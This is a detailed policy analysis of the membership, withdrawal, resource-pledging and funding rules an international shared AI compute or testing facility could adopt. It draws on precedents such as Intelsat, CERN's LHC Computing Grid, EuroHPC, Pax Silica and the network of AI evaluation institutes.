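Seven governments spend €210 million building a shared compute facility, or €30 million each. A year later, when the facility is running well, an eighth government asks to join. If the founders let it in for free, it gets the same access without having taken any risk, and other governments learn that they can save money by waiting. If the founders charge too much, it stays out, and they keep paying all the running costs themselves.

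One compromise is to charge each late joiner an equal share of what the founders spent. The eighth state would owe €210 million divided by eight, or €26.25 million. The founders would split that and get back €3.75 million each, so all eight states would have paid the same amount. A ninth state would owe about €23.3 million on the same terms.

### What a late joiner should pay

The right price depends on how it affects a government's choice between founding and waiting. Suppose the machines last five years, only members can use them, and access is worth €8 million a year to each state after running costs. A government that expects seven others to go ahead could join them at the start, pay €26.25 million for €40 million of benefits, and gain €13.75 million. Or it could wait a year and get €32 million of benefits, minus whatever the founders charge.

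| Terms for joining after one year | Payment | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry | €0 | €32.0m |
| 5% of an equal share of the original cost | €1.3m | €30.7m |
| Equal share of the depreciated value | €21.0m | €11.0m |
| Equal share of the original cost | €26.25m | €5.75m |

The third row assumes that the machines lose a fifth of their original value each year. With free entry, waiting is worth more than twice as much as founding. Founding is better once the entry payment exceeds €18.25 million. The trigger only partly limits waiting, since five of twelve interested states can still wait when the trigger is seven.

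If new members were instead charged for the original cost, no government would join after three years, because it would pay €26.25 million for only €16 million of remaining benefits. An equal share of the depreciated value would by then be €10.5 million, leaving the new member a gain of €5.5 million. Charging for depreciated value seems the better rule for computers, which lose value quickly.

It does ignore the risk that the founders took. If there is a one in four chance that the facility never works, the expected gain from founding falls to

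0.75 × 40 − 26.25 = €3.75 million.

A state that waits pays nothing if the project fails. If the entry payment equals the depreciated value, that state can expect to gain 0.75 × €11 million, or €8.25 million. The payment would have to exceed €27 million to make founding more attractive than waiting, and at that price nobody would join after the second year. Founders of an uncertain project probably need a different kind of reward, such as priority in booking machine time.

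Some organisations charge latecomers very little. The final provisions of the European Patent Convention (*Part XII*) require a new member to pay a non-refundable 5 percent of its share of earlier special contributions. The European Patent Office can afford this because it gets most of its income from applicants' fees. A low entry fee also suits a testing laboratory that publishes its results, because most of its spending goes on current salaries, so a newcomer has few past investments to pay for.

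Entry payments are also easier to enforce than most promises in a non-binding agreement, because the operator of a members-only facility can wait to open a new member's accounts until the member has paid.

### Who may join, and as what

A facility can let any state sign, as GBIF did at first, or let existing members decide whom to admit. CERN's Council decides on each applicant, and since 2010 CERN has considered states from any region that meet its criteria. Admission can take years. According to a talk on enlargement (CERN, 2017), Israel expressed interest in 2008 and became a full member in January 2014, while Romania was a candidate from 2010 until July 2016. A laboratory with unpublished findings about biological weapons needs this much caution, but a computing centre for universities hardly does. Even for the laboratory, a two-thirds vote would be safer than unanimity, which would let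 one member keep out a rival.

Associate status gives a state some benefits while it waits to become a full member. CERN's *Member States* lists 25 members and 11 associates, including Brazil, India and Ukraine. Companies from associate states can bid for CERN contracts, but CERN caps the total value according to what the state pays. It applies a similar cap to permanent jobs for nationals of associates that are on their way to membership. An AI facility could likewise cap each associate's machine time according to what it pays. This would give associates a reason to pay more and make the founders less likely to resent them.

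Poorer states may need easier terms. Bulgaria's full payment for joining the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's rescue fund, would have been €991.9 million. According to the ESM, Bulgaria can defer €388.7 million of that until the end of 2037 and pay the rest in five annual instalments. Deferral is less suitable for an AI facility because its machines will be worthless long before the last payment, so charging poorer members less would be more honest.

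### Intelsat's adjustable shares

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, adjusted its members' shares whenever a state joined or left. Its first terms, which were interim, appear in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library's copy of the treaty and its companion agreement, *Agreement establishing interim arrangements for the System* (1964). An annex gave each prospective founder a quota, which was both its percentage of the cost and its share of the votes. Other states had six months from 20 August 1964 to sign, if the governing committee approved their quotas. After that, they could join on whatever financial conditions the committee set.

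Everyone else's quota shrank proportionally to make room for the newcomers. If the newcomers took 10 percent in total, a founder with 8 percent fell to 7.2 percent. A founder whose quota shrank in this way kept its seat on the committee. States that joined in the first nine months had four weeks to pay, with interest, their percentage of what Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had already spent. The treaty estimated the total cost at $200 million, so a state with a 2 percent quota could expect to pay about $4 million in total.

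The newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17 percent in total, which protected American control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the initial US share as 60.1 percent and its minimum as 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 17 percent cut would reduce 60.1 percent to 49.9. A starting share of about 61 percent would fit. The limit applied to the newcomers' votes, not their number. The annex named 19 prospective members, but at least 33 eventually joined, since Japan is number 33 in the alphabetical list of those that joined in UK Parliament's *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964).

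The founders had promised to renegotiate, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. Under INTELSAT (1971), each member's share of the investment matched its share of the use, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March and whenever a member joined or left. A member whose share rose paid for the increase, and one whose share fell received money. The price was the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts, much like the third row of the table above. A member could ask to keep its old share instead of taking a larger one, if others were willing to take up the difference.

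Forethought, a research organisation, sees Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. In its account, the United States got an agreement within two years because it negotiated with a small group of allies and left the hardest questions for later. It gave up influence in return, as the definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent and took the management away from Comsat.

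A follow-up proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns this into terms of entry. Nine named founders would hold 67 percent of the equity, 52 percent of it American. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23 percent in stages to help pay for successive training runs, but only countries would vote. The remaining 10 percent would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, whether or not they join. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects to be wrong on many specifics.

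Forethought lists several differences between satellites and AGI: AGI has far greater military importance, private companies own almost all the chips, and the United States depends on allies such as the Netherlands for its supply. For a modest shared facility, funding is probably the more important difference. Intelsat charged for every use of its satellites, and those charges repaid its members' capital with a return. A quota was therefore an investment, and a state could reasonably pay interest to buy one late. A university computing centre or testing laboratory may have no paying customers, in which case its members are sharing a cost. A state that thinks the entry price is too high can also rent computing time from a commercial supplier, whereas European governments in 1964 concluded that they could not build a rival satellite system.

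### Pax Silica and the group inside it

Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, has grown with hardly any formal terms for joining. Seven countries (the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) signed its declaration on 12 December 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. Qatar signed a month later, and the United Arab Emirates signed two days after that, becoming the ninth signatory according to Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security*. India also joined early in 2026. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new signatories in one week of June.

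Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the European Union joined that month after France at first opposed it, and counts 24 signatories in September. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, for a total of 26.

Joining seems to have cost no money. Signatories agreed in general terms to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". An Emirati minister told The National (*UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*, 2026) that in return his country would get faster American reviews of its investments, access to technology and a seat at the table. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but notes that foreign companies apparently cannot join the consortia that export them.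 In June, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, also promised partners faster handling of AI goods shipped through Panama, The National reported.

These terms gave countries little reason to join early. The Netherlands attended the first meeting in December without signing and was a member by June, apparently with no penalty for the delay. The delay did no harm because the founders had not built anything that a latecomer could use for free.

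The terms of Pax Silica membership may have tightened after states joined. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, to the 35 governments that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. The draft said that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter, but the wording is broad enough to worry a government considering a shared facility with other middle powers. An accession clause should state whether members may belong to similar projects, and any later change to that rule should apply only to states that accept it.

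On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the Emirates and India. None of the members that joined in June signed. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories want to protect and calls protecting them a shared endeavour. The signatories also resolve to set up working groups, for which the State Department listed five proposed topics, including supply chains, security and the adoption of AI. As a compromise on vocabulary, the declaration refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

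Erez Askal, an Israeli official, said the signatories were translating a shared vision into practical steps, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The steps so far are small, since the declaration provides no money and sets no deadlines or terms for joining or leaving. Shared definitions could be useful if the ten signatories later coordinate export controls or investment reviews, but they do not yet commit the signatories to any spending. The group was likely to grow, as Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews.

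A smaller group inside a larger one makes more sense when its members pay for something they can keep from the rest. Thirty states could share testing methods and published results under a loose agreement, while eight of them pay for a computer and divide its time. The other 22 would know the staff and the standards, which should make it easier to join the eight, but they might be content with the loose agreement. An AI facility could therefore limit how long a state can remain outside the smaller group, as GBIF does for its associate countries.

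### Giving notice and settling up

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can leave a non-binding agreement at any time, but a withdrawal clause is still useful there because it lets the other members know how much warning to expect and what the departing state intends to pay.

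In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that an agreement to cap the computing power used in training last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Governments' views of AI are likely to change faster than their views in most fields, so they will probably want a plausible way out before they sign. If the agreement gives them too little freedom, they may break it instead. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a data centre so far, which took about four months. A country outside the agreement might build a competing one in that time, and the members would need to respond before it was ready.

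Four months is a short notice period, although about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a collection that Finke cites had shorter ones. The Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two. Members of a shared facility don't need to leave quickly to stay ahead of a rival, so the notice period should follow the budget calendar. A year's notice, ending with a financial year, would give the remaining members time to ask their parliaments for more money or find a replacement.

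A departing state's remaining payments matter more than the length of its notice period. INTELSAT required only three months' notice, but a member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice and normally remained responsible for its share of contracts that INTELSAT had authorised before then. If the compute facility's eight members equally shared a five-year electricity contract at €16 million a year, a state that left after two years would owe an eighth of the remaining €48 million, or €6 million. The state's grant contract with the host should include that obligation.

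The departing state may also want some of its capital back. After two years the machines are worth €126 million on paper, and its share is €15.75 million. If the other seven had to cover that at once, each would pay €2.25 million just as its running costs were going up. Intelsat paid former members out of its revenue, after covering its operating costs and repaying capital to the members that stayed. A facility without revenue could wait until a new member buys in and pass the money on to the state that left. Intelsat's interim agreement had an even simpler solution. It let a state transfer its place to another with the committee's approval.

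States sometimes rejoin agreements they have left. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it soon afterwards and then gave notice of withdrawal again. A member of a shared compute facility might leave just before the others pay to replace the machines, then return afterwards. The buy-in rule prevents this if it applies to returning members, because they must still pay their share of the new machines.

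A fixed term also changes behaviour before it ends. Finke warns that AI developers who expect restrictions to lapse could spend the final period preparing to expand. A shared facility is more likely to decline, because good staff leave and nobody orders machines that will outlast the agreement. Members could decide on renewal at least 18 months before the term ends, while the facility is still worth keeping.

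### Access to data after leaving

On the day a state leaves, the operator can close its accounts and give its researchers a few weeks to retrieve their own files, but it cannot take back what the state's officials have learned. For example, they may have read an unpublished report on how a model helps with cyberattacks. If their government passes that information on, a non-binding text gives the other members no legal remedy. Individual confidentiality agreements and contracts with the participating agencies can offer some protection if they remain in force after withdrawal. Another safeguard is to let members read the most sensitive findings only on the facility's own machines.

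If a departing state withdraws data it contributed, such as a health ministry's records, the remaining members may be unable to repeat tests that relied on it. The agreement could allow the facility to keep contributed data for checking past results but not for new work. Governments should settle this when they hand over the data, since a state that leaves after a quarrel is unlikely to let the others keep it.

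### When membership falls below the trigger

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its negotiators choose otherwise. The Genocide Convention of 1948 needed 20 states to take effect and would lapse if withdrawals left fewer than 16. A lower threshold for staying in force is sensible for a shared facility too, because a project usually needs fewer members to continue than to begin.

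In the earlier example, the trigger was seven members, and the facility cost €120 million a year and was worth €20 million a year to each member. If €40 million of that annual cost was for construction, the cost falls to €80 million once construction is paid off. Four members would then break even, and five would each pay €16 million a year, for a net gain of €4 million. A rule that dissolved the agreement whenever membership fell below seven would close the facility even if five members wanted to keep it.

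The agreement could instead require a meeting within, say, 60 days of any notice that would take membership below the trigger. The remaining members would see a revised budget and choose whether to continue, shrink the facility or close it. Each should be able to leave on the same date as the state that gave notice, without serving a separate notice period. Otherwise a cautious government might give notice as soon as it heard a rumour that another might leave, to avoid being one of the last few members covering the costs.

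## Creating a resource body that cannot give orders

A shared facility has to settle every year what its members will supply and who will use it. A body with no power over the members can do most of this work, because most of it is collecting, checking and publishing figures.

Suppose eight states keep their AI computers at home and offer some of their computing time to one another's researchers. In spring the secretariat asks for pledges, and the states offer 40 million chip-hours for the following year. Researchers request 70 million. A panel of experts strikes out duplicated experiments and padded estimates, and finds that 50 million hours are justified. The secretariat publishes the gap of 10 million and asks the states for more. They add 4 million, which brings the total to 44 million and leaves a shortfall of 6 million. At the end of that year the secretariat reports that the states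 made 41 million hours available and that researchers used 37 million.

Cutting the last 6 million hours is the only step bound to upset someone. An equal cut would take 12 percent from every project. But a state that supplies 15 million of the 44 million hours available might hint that it will offer less next time unless its own researchers keep all 10 million of their hours. If the other states give in, their projects lose 15 percent instead. The agreement therefore has to specify who makes the cut, even if nobody can order a state to supply more.

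### Joining the physics grid

The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid has worked roughly like this for about twenty years. It stores and analyses data from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, where four large collaborations of physicists, called experiments, each run a detector (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb). The computers belong to CERN (Tier 0), large national centres with round-the-clock support (Tier 1) and smaller centres, many of them at universities (Tier 2). In 2017 CERN accounted for 23 percent of the pledged processing power, Tier 1 for 34 percent and Tier 2 for 43 percent (Bird 2017, *WLCG Resources*).

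Each funding agency or institute signs a memorandum with CERN, as WLCG's *Memorandum of Understanding* explains. In *WLCG (Worldwide LHC Computing Grid)*, a set of slides about integrating a site, Santana (2020) calls the commitment a "non legal" promise to provide resources.

The grid has no critical-mass trigger. Once a new member and CERN have both signed, the grid's staff add the member's computers to the monitoring and accounting systems, regardless of who else has signed. The United Kingdom signed in March 2006 and Greece in June 2013. By October 2007 the funders of the 11 Tier 1 centres had all signed except Finland, Norway and Sweden, which shared a Nordic centre, according to WLCG's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2007). The others did not have to wait for them. CERN was building the collider anyway, and each additional centre was useful however many there were already.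 A trigger matters more for a new laboratory, because a state asked to pay first has no such assurance.

Members must meet minimum service levels. GridPP (2014), the British part of the grid, reproduces those for Tier 1 centres. A centre must be available to receive data from CERN 99 percent of the time while the accelerator is running. It has 12 hours to respond if that service stops, and two hours for most other services during the main working period. The British centre's availability rose from 92 percent in 2009 to 99.5 percent in 2013. An AI facility would need similar minimums, because pledged hours are of little use if the machine keeps failing halfway through jobs.

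Small contributors can meet the standard together. Under the clause in Law Insider's *Common use of PARTIES TO THIS MOU Clause in Contracts*, a federation of several institutions counts as a single member. The same arrangement would suit three small states that could run one reliable AI cluster together but not one each.

### The yearly round

CERN's chief scientific officer chairs the funders' review board, which meets every April and October. Each funding agency has one voting representative, and managers from CERN and the grid attend without votes. A separate scrutiny group of experts examines the experiments' requests before each meeting.

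Each spring the experts confirm what the experiments need for the following year, because buying equipment on this scale takes about a year. Each autumn the funders confirm their pledges for that year, and the experts take a first look at the year after. The funders enter their pledges in an online database. The deadline for 2027 pledges was 14 September 2026.

The organisers originally wanted to look three to five years ahead. Bird reports that this was impractical because the experiments could not foresee the collider's running conditions, and the funding agencies mostly did not know their budgets or would not discuss them. An AI facility that plans to sign a five-year lease based on yearly pledges should expect the same difficulty.

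In autumn 2023 the scrutiny group had eleven members, nine from funding countries or regions and two from CERN, according to a report by the group's own members (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2023). The group recommends how much computing each experiment should get, given the physics programme that CERN has approved. The memorandum bars it from negotiating with the centres over how much they supply. This separates what a project needs from who will pay for it, and funders have less reason to suspect an expert's estimate when the expert won't be asking them for money.

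For the autumn 2024 review, the group asked for the experiments' documents by 3 September and had to report by 14 October, according to its spring report, C-RSG (2024). Six weeks is feasible because only four experiments submit requests. An AI computing centre might receive hundreds of applications from fields that have little in common, and its experts would need either more time or a simple rule for small requests.

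### Who makes the cut

Under the signed memorandum, which Bird quotes, the review board approves the experiments' requests but only takes note of the funders' pledges. A 2004 draft from CERN would have had the board endorse the pledges of CERN and the Tier 1 centres each year. If the pledges fall short, the board asks for more. If a shortfall remains, it refers the matter to the LHC experiments committee, a CERN body that reviews the experiments' technical work and can require the experiments to reduce or prioritize their requests.

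The grid's users can therefore be given orders, since a committee can make an experiment plan to store less data. Nobody has that power over the countries that supply the equipment, so Italy can't be made to buy more disks. The experiments presumably comply because their detectors are useless without CERN's collider.

ALICE's computing shortage in the early 2010s ended when its users reduced their demand. The funders' review board was concerned that pledges did not fully match ALICE's long-term needs. Tsesmelis (2012), secretary of the LHC experiments committee, reported in April 2012 that ALICE had taken several measures to reduce its computing requirements. WLCG's risk register still relies on users to adjust. If funding agencies cannot pay for enough capacity, the experiments are to prioritise their physics and accept that some of it will be late or won't happen.

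Sometimes the gap arises because the collider runs more than planned. In 2016 it delivered stable beams at least 60 percent of the time on average, when planners had assumed 37 percent. The extra running time produced more data, and the experiments' estimates for 2017 rose by 20 to 30 percent between April and September. WLCG (2016) wrote to the funders asking them to look for extra capacity, but acknowledged that many purchases were already under way and additions might miss the start of the resource year in April. In May 2017 Bird reported that some of the pledged equipment was still not running but that all of it should be by June. Funders were free to decline the request, and they could not have met it on time even if ordered to, because the equipment takes so long to buy.

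In a harsher, more recent decision, the review board had by June 2026 halved the increases in disk space for CMS and ALICE, according to minutes of WLCG's management board. The experiments committee then drafted recommendations on "dark data", files that take up space but aren't listed in any catalogue. It also asked for concrete measures to narrow the gaps between what the experiments need, what the centres pledge and what the centres have installed. A task force is working on new rules for planning and pledging.

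### What one pledge looks like from inside

In a grid of this kind, members calculate their pledges with a formula and then make purchases to meet them. *ALICE-USA Computing Project PEAP 2026 Overview* (Chakaberia, 2026) describes the American contribution to ALICE. The US group has 44 of the 535 people, excluding CERN's, in the headcount that ALICE uses to share running costs, so it owes 8.22 percent of the requirement. The group expects its headcount to fall to 39 in 2027.

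| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing ALICE requires (thousand units) | 1,420 | 1,530 | 1,580 |
| US share of that | 116.8 | 125.8 | 115.2 |
| US plan: its own machines | 108 | 106 | 114 |
| US plan: spare time on other machines | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Disk space ALICE requires (petabytes) | 156 | 179 | 201 |
| US share of that | 12.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| US plan | 13.7 | 15.2 | 16.7 |

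On paper, the 2026 plan covers 100 percent of the processing pledge and 103 percent of the disk pledge, but the group's own machines would supply only 84 percent of the processing. The rest depends on spare computing time on other machines, and the group's allocation on one large American supercomputer was less than half its 2025 level.

The disk figure also assumes purchases. Chakaberia reports that the group received almost no money for hardware in 2025 and that the AI boom has since pushed up prices, with a recent server quote about double what the group paid a year or so earlier. *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR* (2026), a slide deck from the French physics institute IN2P3, reports that the price of flash memory wafers rose about 250 percent within a year. Without new disks, the group would have about 13.7 petabytes for a pledge of 14.7, or 93 percent. If the review board's cut applies to the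 22 petabytes that ALICE expected to add in 2027, the experiment will have about 190 petabytes instead of 201, which would also reduce the American share.

These figures cover one country's support for one experiment, while the whole grid's pledges in 2017 came to 5.2 million units of processing, 395 petabytes of disk and 590 of tape. The processing units come from a benchmark, a standard set of calculations that measures how much physics work a computer can do. Without a benchmark, a centre could fulfil its pledge with a large number of slow processors. Governments that share AI chips will need a similar measure, and will have to revise it as the chips change.

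### Pledged, installed and used

The grid keeps separate records of how much computing capacity members pledged, how much they made available and how much the experiments used. If a centre pledges 100 units and installs 80, the review board can ask the centre's funder for the missing 20. If the centre installs all 100 but physicists use only 60, a request for more is hard to justify.

Missed pledges do not always cause harm. GridPP (2011) reported in March that the British centre would not meet its tape pledge until October because a new generation of tape drives was late. The staff expected no trouble, since the experiments were storing data slowly enough for the centre's existing tape capacity. A rule that fined every late delivery would have penalised the centre for a delay that affected nobody.

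Centres have also supplied more than they promised. CERN's review board minutes (2011) record that the experiments were using nearly all Tier 1 and Tier 2 capacity and that some Tier 2 centres were delivering more than their pledges. Campana (2024) put the extra capacity at grid sites above 40 percent. One likely reason is that funders pledge only what they are sure they can deliver, because they know that what they deliver will be reported. The surplus helps the physicists, but they cannot plan around it, and a funder that needs the machines for something else can withdraw it without breaking its pledge.

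The grid's usage records are weaker outside its own sites, where the experiments monitor their own use of supercomputers and other machines. Campana reported that the grid was still working on a combined view of this use. According to the 2024 scrutiny report, the experiments found that even the grid's own records needed various adjustments. An AI facility should therefore decide whose usage records are authoritative before members disagree about them.

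### Keeping the rules up to date

In May 2024 the members approved their first overhaul of the memorandum's annexes in about 20 years, although they were supposed to review the annexes every year. Jones (2022) had pointed out in *WLCG MoU Annexes* that one annex was still a schedule for 2006 to 2008. Nobody wanted to change the main text, which Jones called almost "sacred", because that would mean collecting all the signatures again. Meinhard (2024) records in *Collaboration Board Meeting* that several obsolete annexes had to be kept because the main text refers to them.

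A non-binding text is therefore easy to amend only if its amendment clause makes it easy, as GBIF's does. An AI facility's hardware and tests will change every year, so the minimum levels and measuring units should be in annexes that the resource body can revise itself.

### A board that can decide

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers with money from the European Union and participating states. It is a body under EU law, and its governing board makes binding decisions. Under the 2021 Council regulation, the European Commission casts half of the votes on behalf of the EU, and the states share the other half. Decisions on general business need 75 percent of all votes, so the Commission can block any of them but needs at least half of the states' votes to pass one. For some decisions about a particular supercomputer, the states' votes depend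 on how much they contribute to it.

The access rules settle in advance much of what the eight states in the earlier example had to argue about. The EU gets a share of each machine's time equal to its share of the cost, which is up to half for the largest machines. Researchers across the participating states compete for that time through calls for proposals, under conditions that the governing board sets. The rest goes to the host country or to the group of countries that helped pay. On LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, half of the time goes to the EU's pool, and the consortium countries divide the other half according to their contributions.

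So even a board with real authority decides only about the part of the machine bought with common money. States with no common budget can adopt the same division without creating a board. If the eight states kept half of their 44 million hours for their own researchers and pooled the other half, they would have to bargain over only 22 million hours.

### The network of AI evaluators

The nearest existing equivalent for testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

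The network took its present name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain also became Network Coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference. They compare testing methods, try to agree on what makes a good evaluation, and have tested models together.

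The network has no publicly known common budget. When the network launched, the US government announced more than $11 million from several funders for research on AI-generated content, but that money did not pay for a central staff. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes joint funding so that the network could set up a secretariat, keep working between meetings and help members with fewer resources take part. Without a secretariat, much depends on how many officials the coordinator can spare.

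The network also cannot require a member to run a test, lend staff or share a result, and it has no authority over developers. These limits matter because members have unequal access to models. The British and American institutes have had agreements with leading developers that allow testing before release. When one of them finds a serious problem in an unreleased model, the other members learn about it only if that institute chooses to tell them and its agreement with the developer allows it. A published list of what each member can offer, such as 20 weeks of a specialist's time or a secure computer, would be a modest first step toward a pledging round like the physicists'.

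### What the members gain from a weak body

States can accept a body that cannot give orders without deciding how much authority to give up. Their parliaments keep control of the money, and in the grid, the computers stay in their own countries. Several governments that would refuse to let foreign officials direct a national computer will let them publish a table showing how much it was used.

A weak body can still influence a budget. In 2014 the managers of Britain's Tier 1 centre compared several funding levels, from 17.5 full-time staff down to four. With seven or four staff, the centre would have stopped processing data for the experiments. In their paper, the managers cited the memorandum's expectation that members stay for the lifetime of the collider and warned that closing the centre would be "hugely damaging" to the reputation of the British research council that funded it. They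 were defending their own jobs, so they had reason to make the promise sound as serious as possible. But they could point to a signed text, and Britain still had a Tier 1 centre ten years later.

Such a body may take longer to set up than claimed. CERN had a draft agreement in 2004, but the Nordic signatures were still missing about three years later. The grid could start without them, but an agreement that needed every signature would have had to wait.

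### Where the bargaining goes

Critics can reply that if the body has no power, whoever supplies the most will make the hard allocation decisions. Parts of the grid's structure support this objection. Funders pledge capacity to a particular experiment rather than to a common pool, so they largely decide who benefits before any board meets. In 2014 the British centre provided about 30 percent of LHCb's computing and storage worldwide but only 2.5 percent of ALICE's Tier 1 capacity. If ATLAS had machines to spare while ALICE was short, the review board could not simply reassign them to ALICE.

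The large contributors that fund Tier 1 centres also have seats on the overview board, which resolves conflicts and meets about four times a year. Jones does not list the funders of Tier 2 centres among the board's members, although those centres supplied 43 percent of the pledged processing power in 2017. The American contributions to ATLAS and CMS come under separate agreements. CERN's director-general appoints the project leader after consulting the members, many of whom said at the 2024 meeting that they wanted a more transparent and balanced procedure.

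This doesn't prove that rich countries settle the allocations privately, and a vote might not stop them if they do, since EuroHPC's members can also make deals before a meeting. But everyone knows the weights in a formal vote, so a small state can see how it lost, whereas informal bargaining gives it much less to object to.

A drafter can reduce the problem without giving the body power over the members. If the states cannot agree within a month, projects could automatically lose their time in order of the published ranking, starting with the lowest. States could earmark part of their pledge for their own researchers, up to a limit set in the text, and would have to publish the earmark. In the earlier example, a limit of half would let the largest contributor reserve 7.5 million of its 15 million hours. It could still threaten to pledge less next year, but it would have to do so openly, and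 the other members could calculate what it stood to gain.

### Conditions an AI facility would lack

The physicists who use the grid in each country are usually close colleagues of the people who ask the national agency to pay for it. If Spain misses its pledge, Spanish physicists suffer and complain in Madrid. The experiments also credit the grid's members in their papers. An AI facility for medicine, climate research and language technology would have users who barely know one another, and a project in Kenya that lost its computing time would have little influence on a finance ministry in Canada.

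Physicists also broadly agree on what the machines are for. CERN approves the experiments' programmes before experts review the computing, so the experts can focus on how much each programme needs. AI research has no approved common programme, so a reviewer comparing a crop forecast with a safety test would have to judge which matters more, and governments may not accept an expert's answer. Some results would also have commercial or military value, which is rarely true in particle physics, and this would give members a reason to favour their own applicants.

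The grid's work divides easily too. Its computers were already handling more than a million jobs a day in 2011, and most can run separately because each collision is a separate event. If 5 percent of the processing power fails to arrive, the analysis takes a little longer. Training a large AI model, by contrast, needs many closely connected chips for weeks, so chips split evenly between two countries may not be a usable substitute for a single cluster. Testing models is easier to divide because different centres can run different tests.

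The hardest condition to reproduce is CERN's leverage over its users, who have no other collider to use. Researchers who lose time on a shared AI computer can rent time elsewhere if they have the money, or appeal to their governments if they don't. The resource body can gain some of CERN's leverage if the machines' operators agree to open accounts only for projects it has approved.

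## Paying for the facility

The facility in the earlier examples costs €120 million a year. That would pay for one of the world's best-funded laboratories for testing AI models. If the members spent it on computing, they would get a good university machine, but nothing close to what the leading companies have.

### What €120 million buys

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, without saying over what period (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million (FedScoop,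 *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*), but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what it would need.

Large AI computing facilities are expensive. Canada has a C$890 million programme to build a public AI supercomputer, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Britain pledged up to £750 million in 2025 for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, Out-Law News reported. The European Union wants seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion.

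| Facility | Cost | In euros, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | $10m a year | €9m a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m a year | €76m a year |
| Canada's public AI supercomputer | C$890m programme | €550m |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Up to £750m | Up to €860m |
| One EU gigafactory, on average | €4.3bn | €4.3bn |

The conversions assume €1.15 to the pound, €0.86 to the US dollar and €0.62 to the Canadian dollar.

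The British budget and Obernolte's estimate both come to less than €90 million a year, so €120 million looks like enough for a serious testing laboratory, apart from some computing costs. The British figure of £66 million doesn't include AISI's priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion. A joint laboratory would need similar access from its host, or it would have to use its own budget to rent machines.

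The gigafactories give a rough price for a compute facility. Four are to have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That makes 600,000 chips for €30 billion, or €50,000 per chip, which presumably includes buildings and networks. At that price, €120 million buys 2,400 chips. The investor Brookfield, cited in Mondaq's *Canada Promotes Investment In Sovereign, Large‑scale AI Data Centres* (2026), estimates that each megawatt of a large data centre costs about $10 million for construction and over $30 million for computing equipment. By that estimate, €120 million would buy at most 3.5 megawatts, enough for roughly 2,000 chips.

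The members also have to pay for electricity and staff. If they spend half of each year's budget on hardware and keep each chip for five years, they will eventually own about 6,000 chips of mixed ages. That is a quarter of the 24,000 in JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, and 8 percent of the smallest gigafactory. Split among twelve states, it is 500 chips each. Renting 500 chips all year would cost €8.8 million at €2 per chip per hour and €13.1 million at €3, while an equal share of the facility costs €10 million. Pooling therefore saves the average member little, unless its researchers sometimes need thousands of chips at once.

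### How quickly chips lose value

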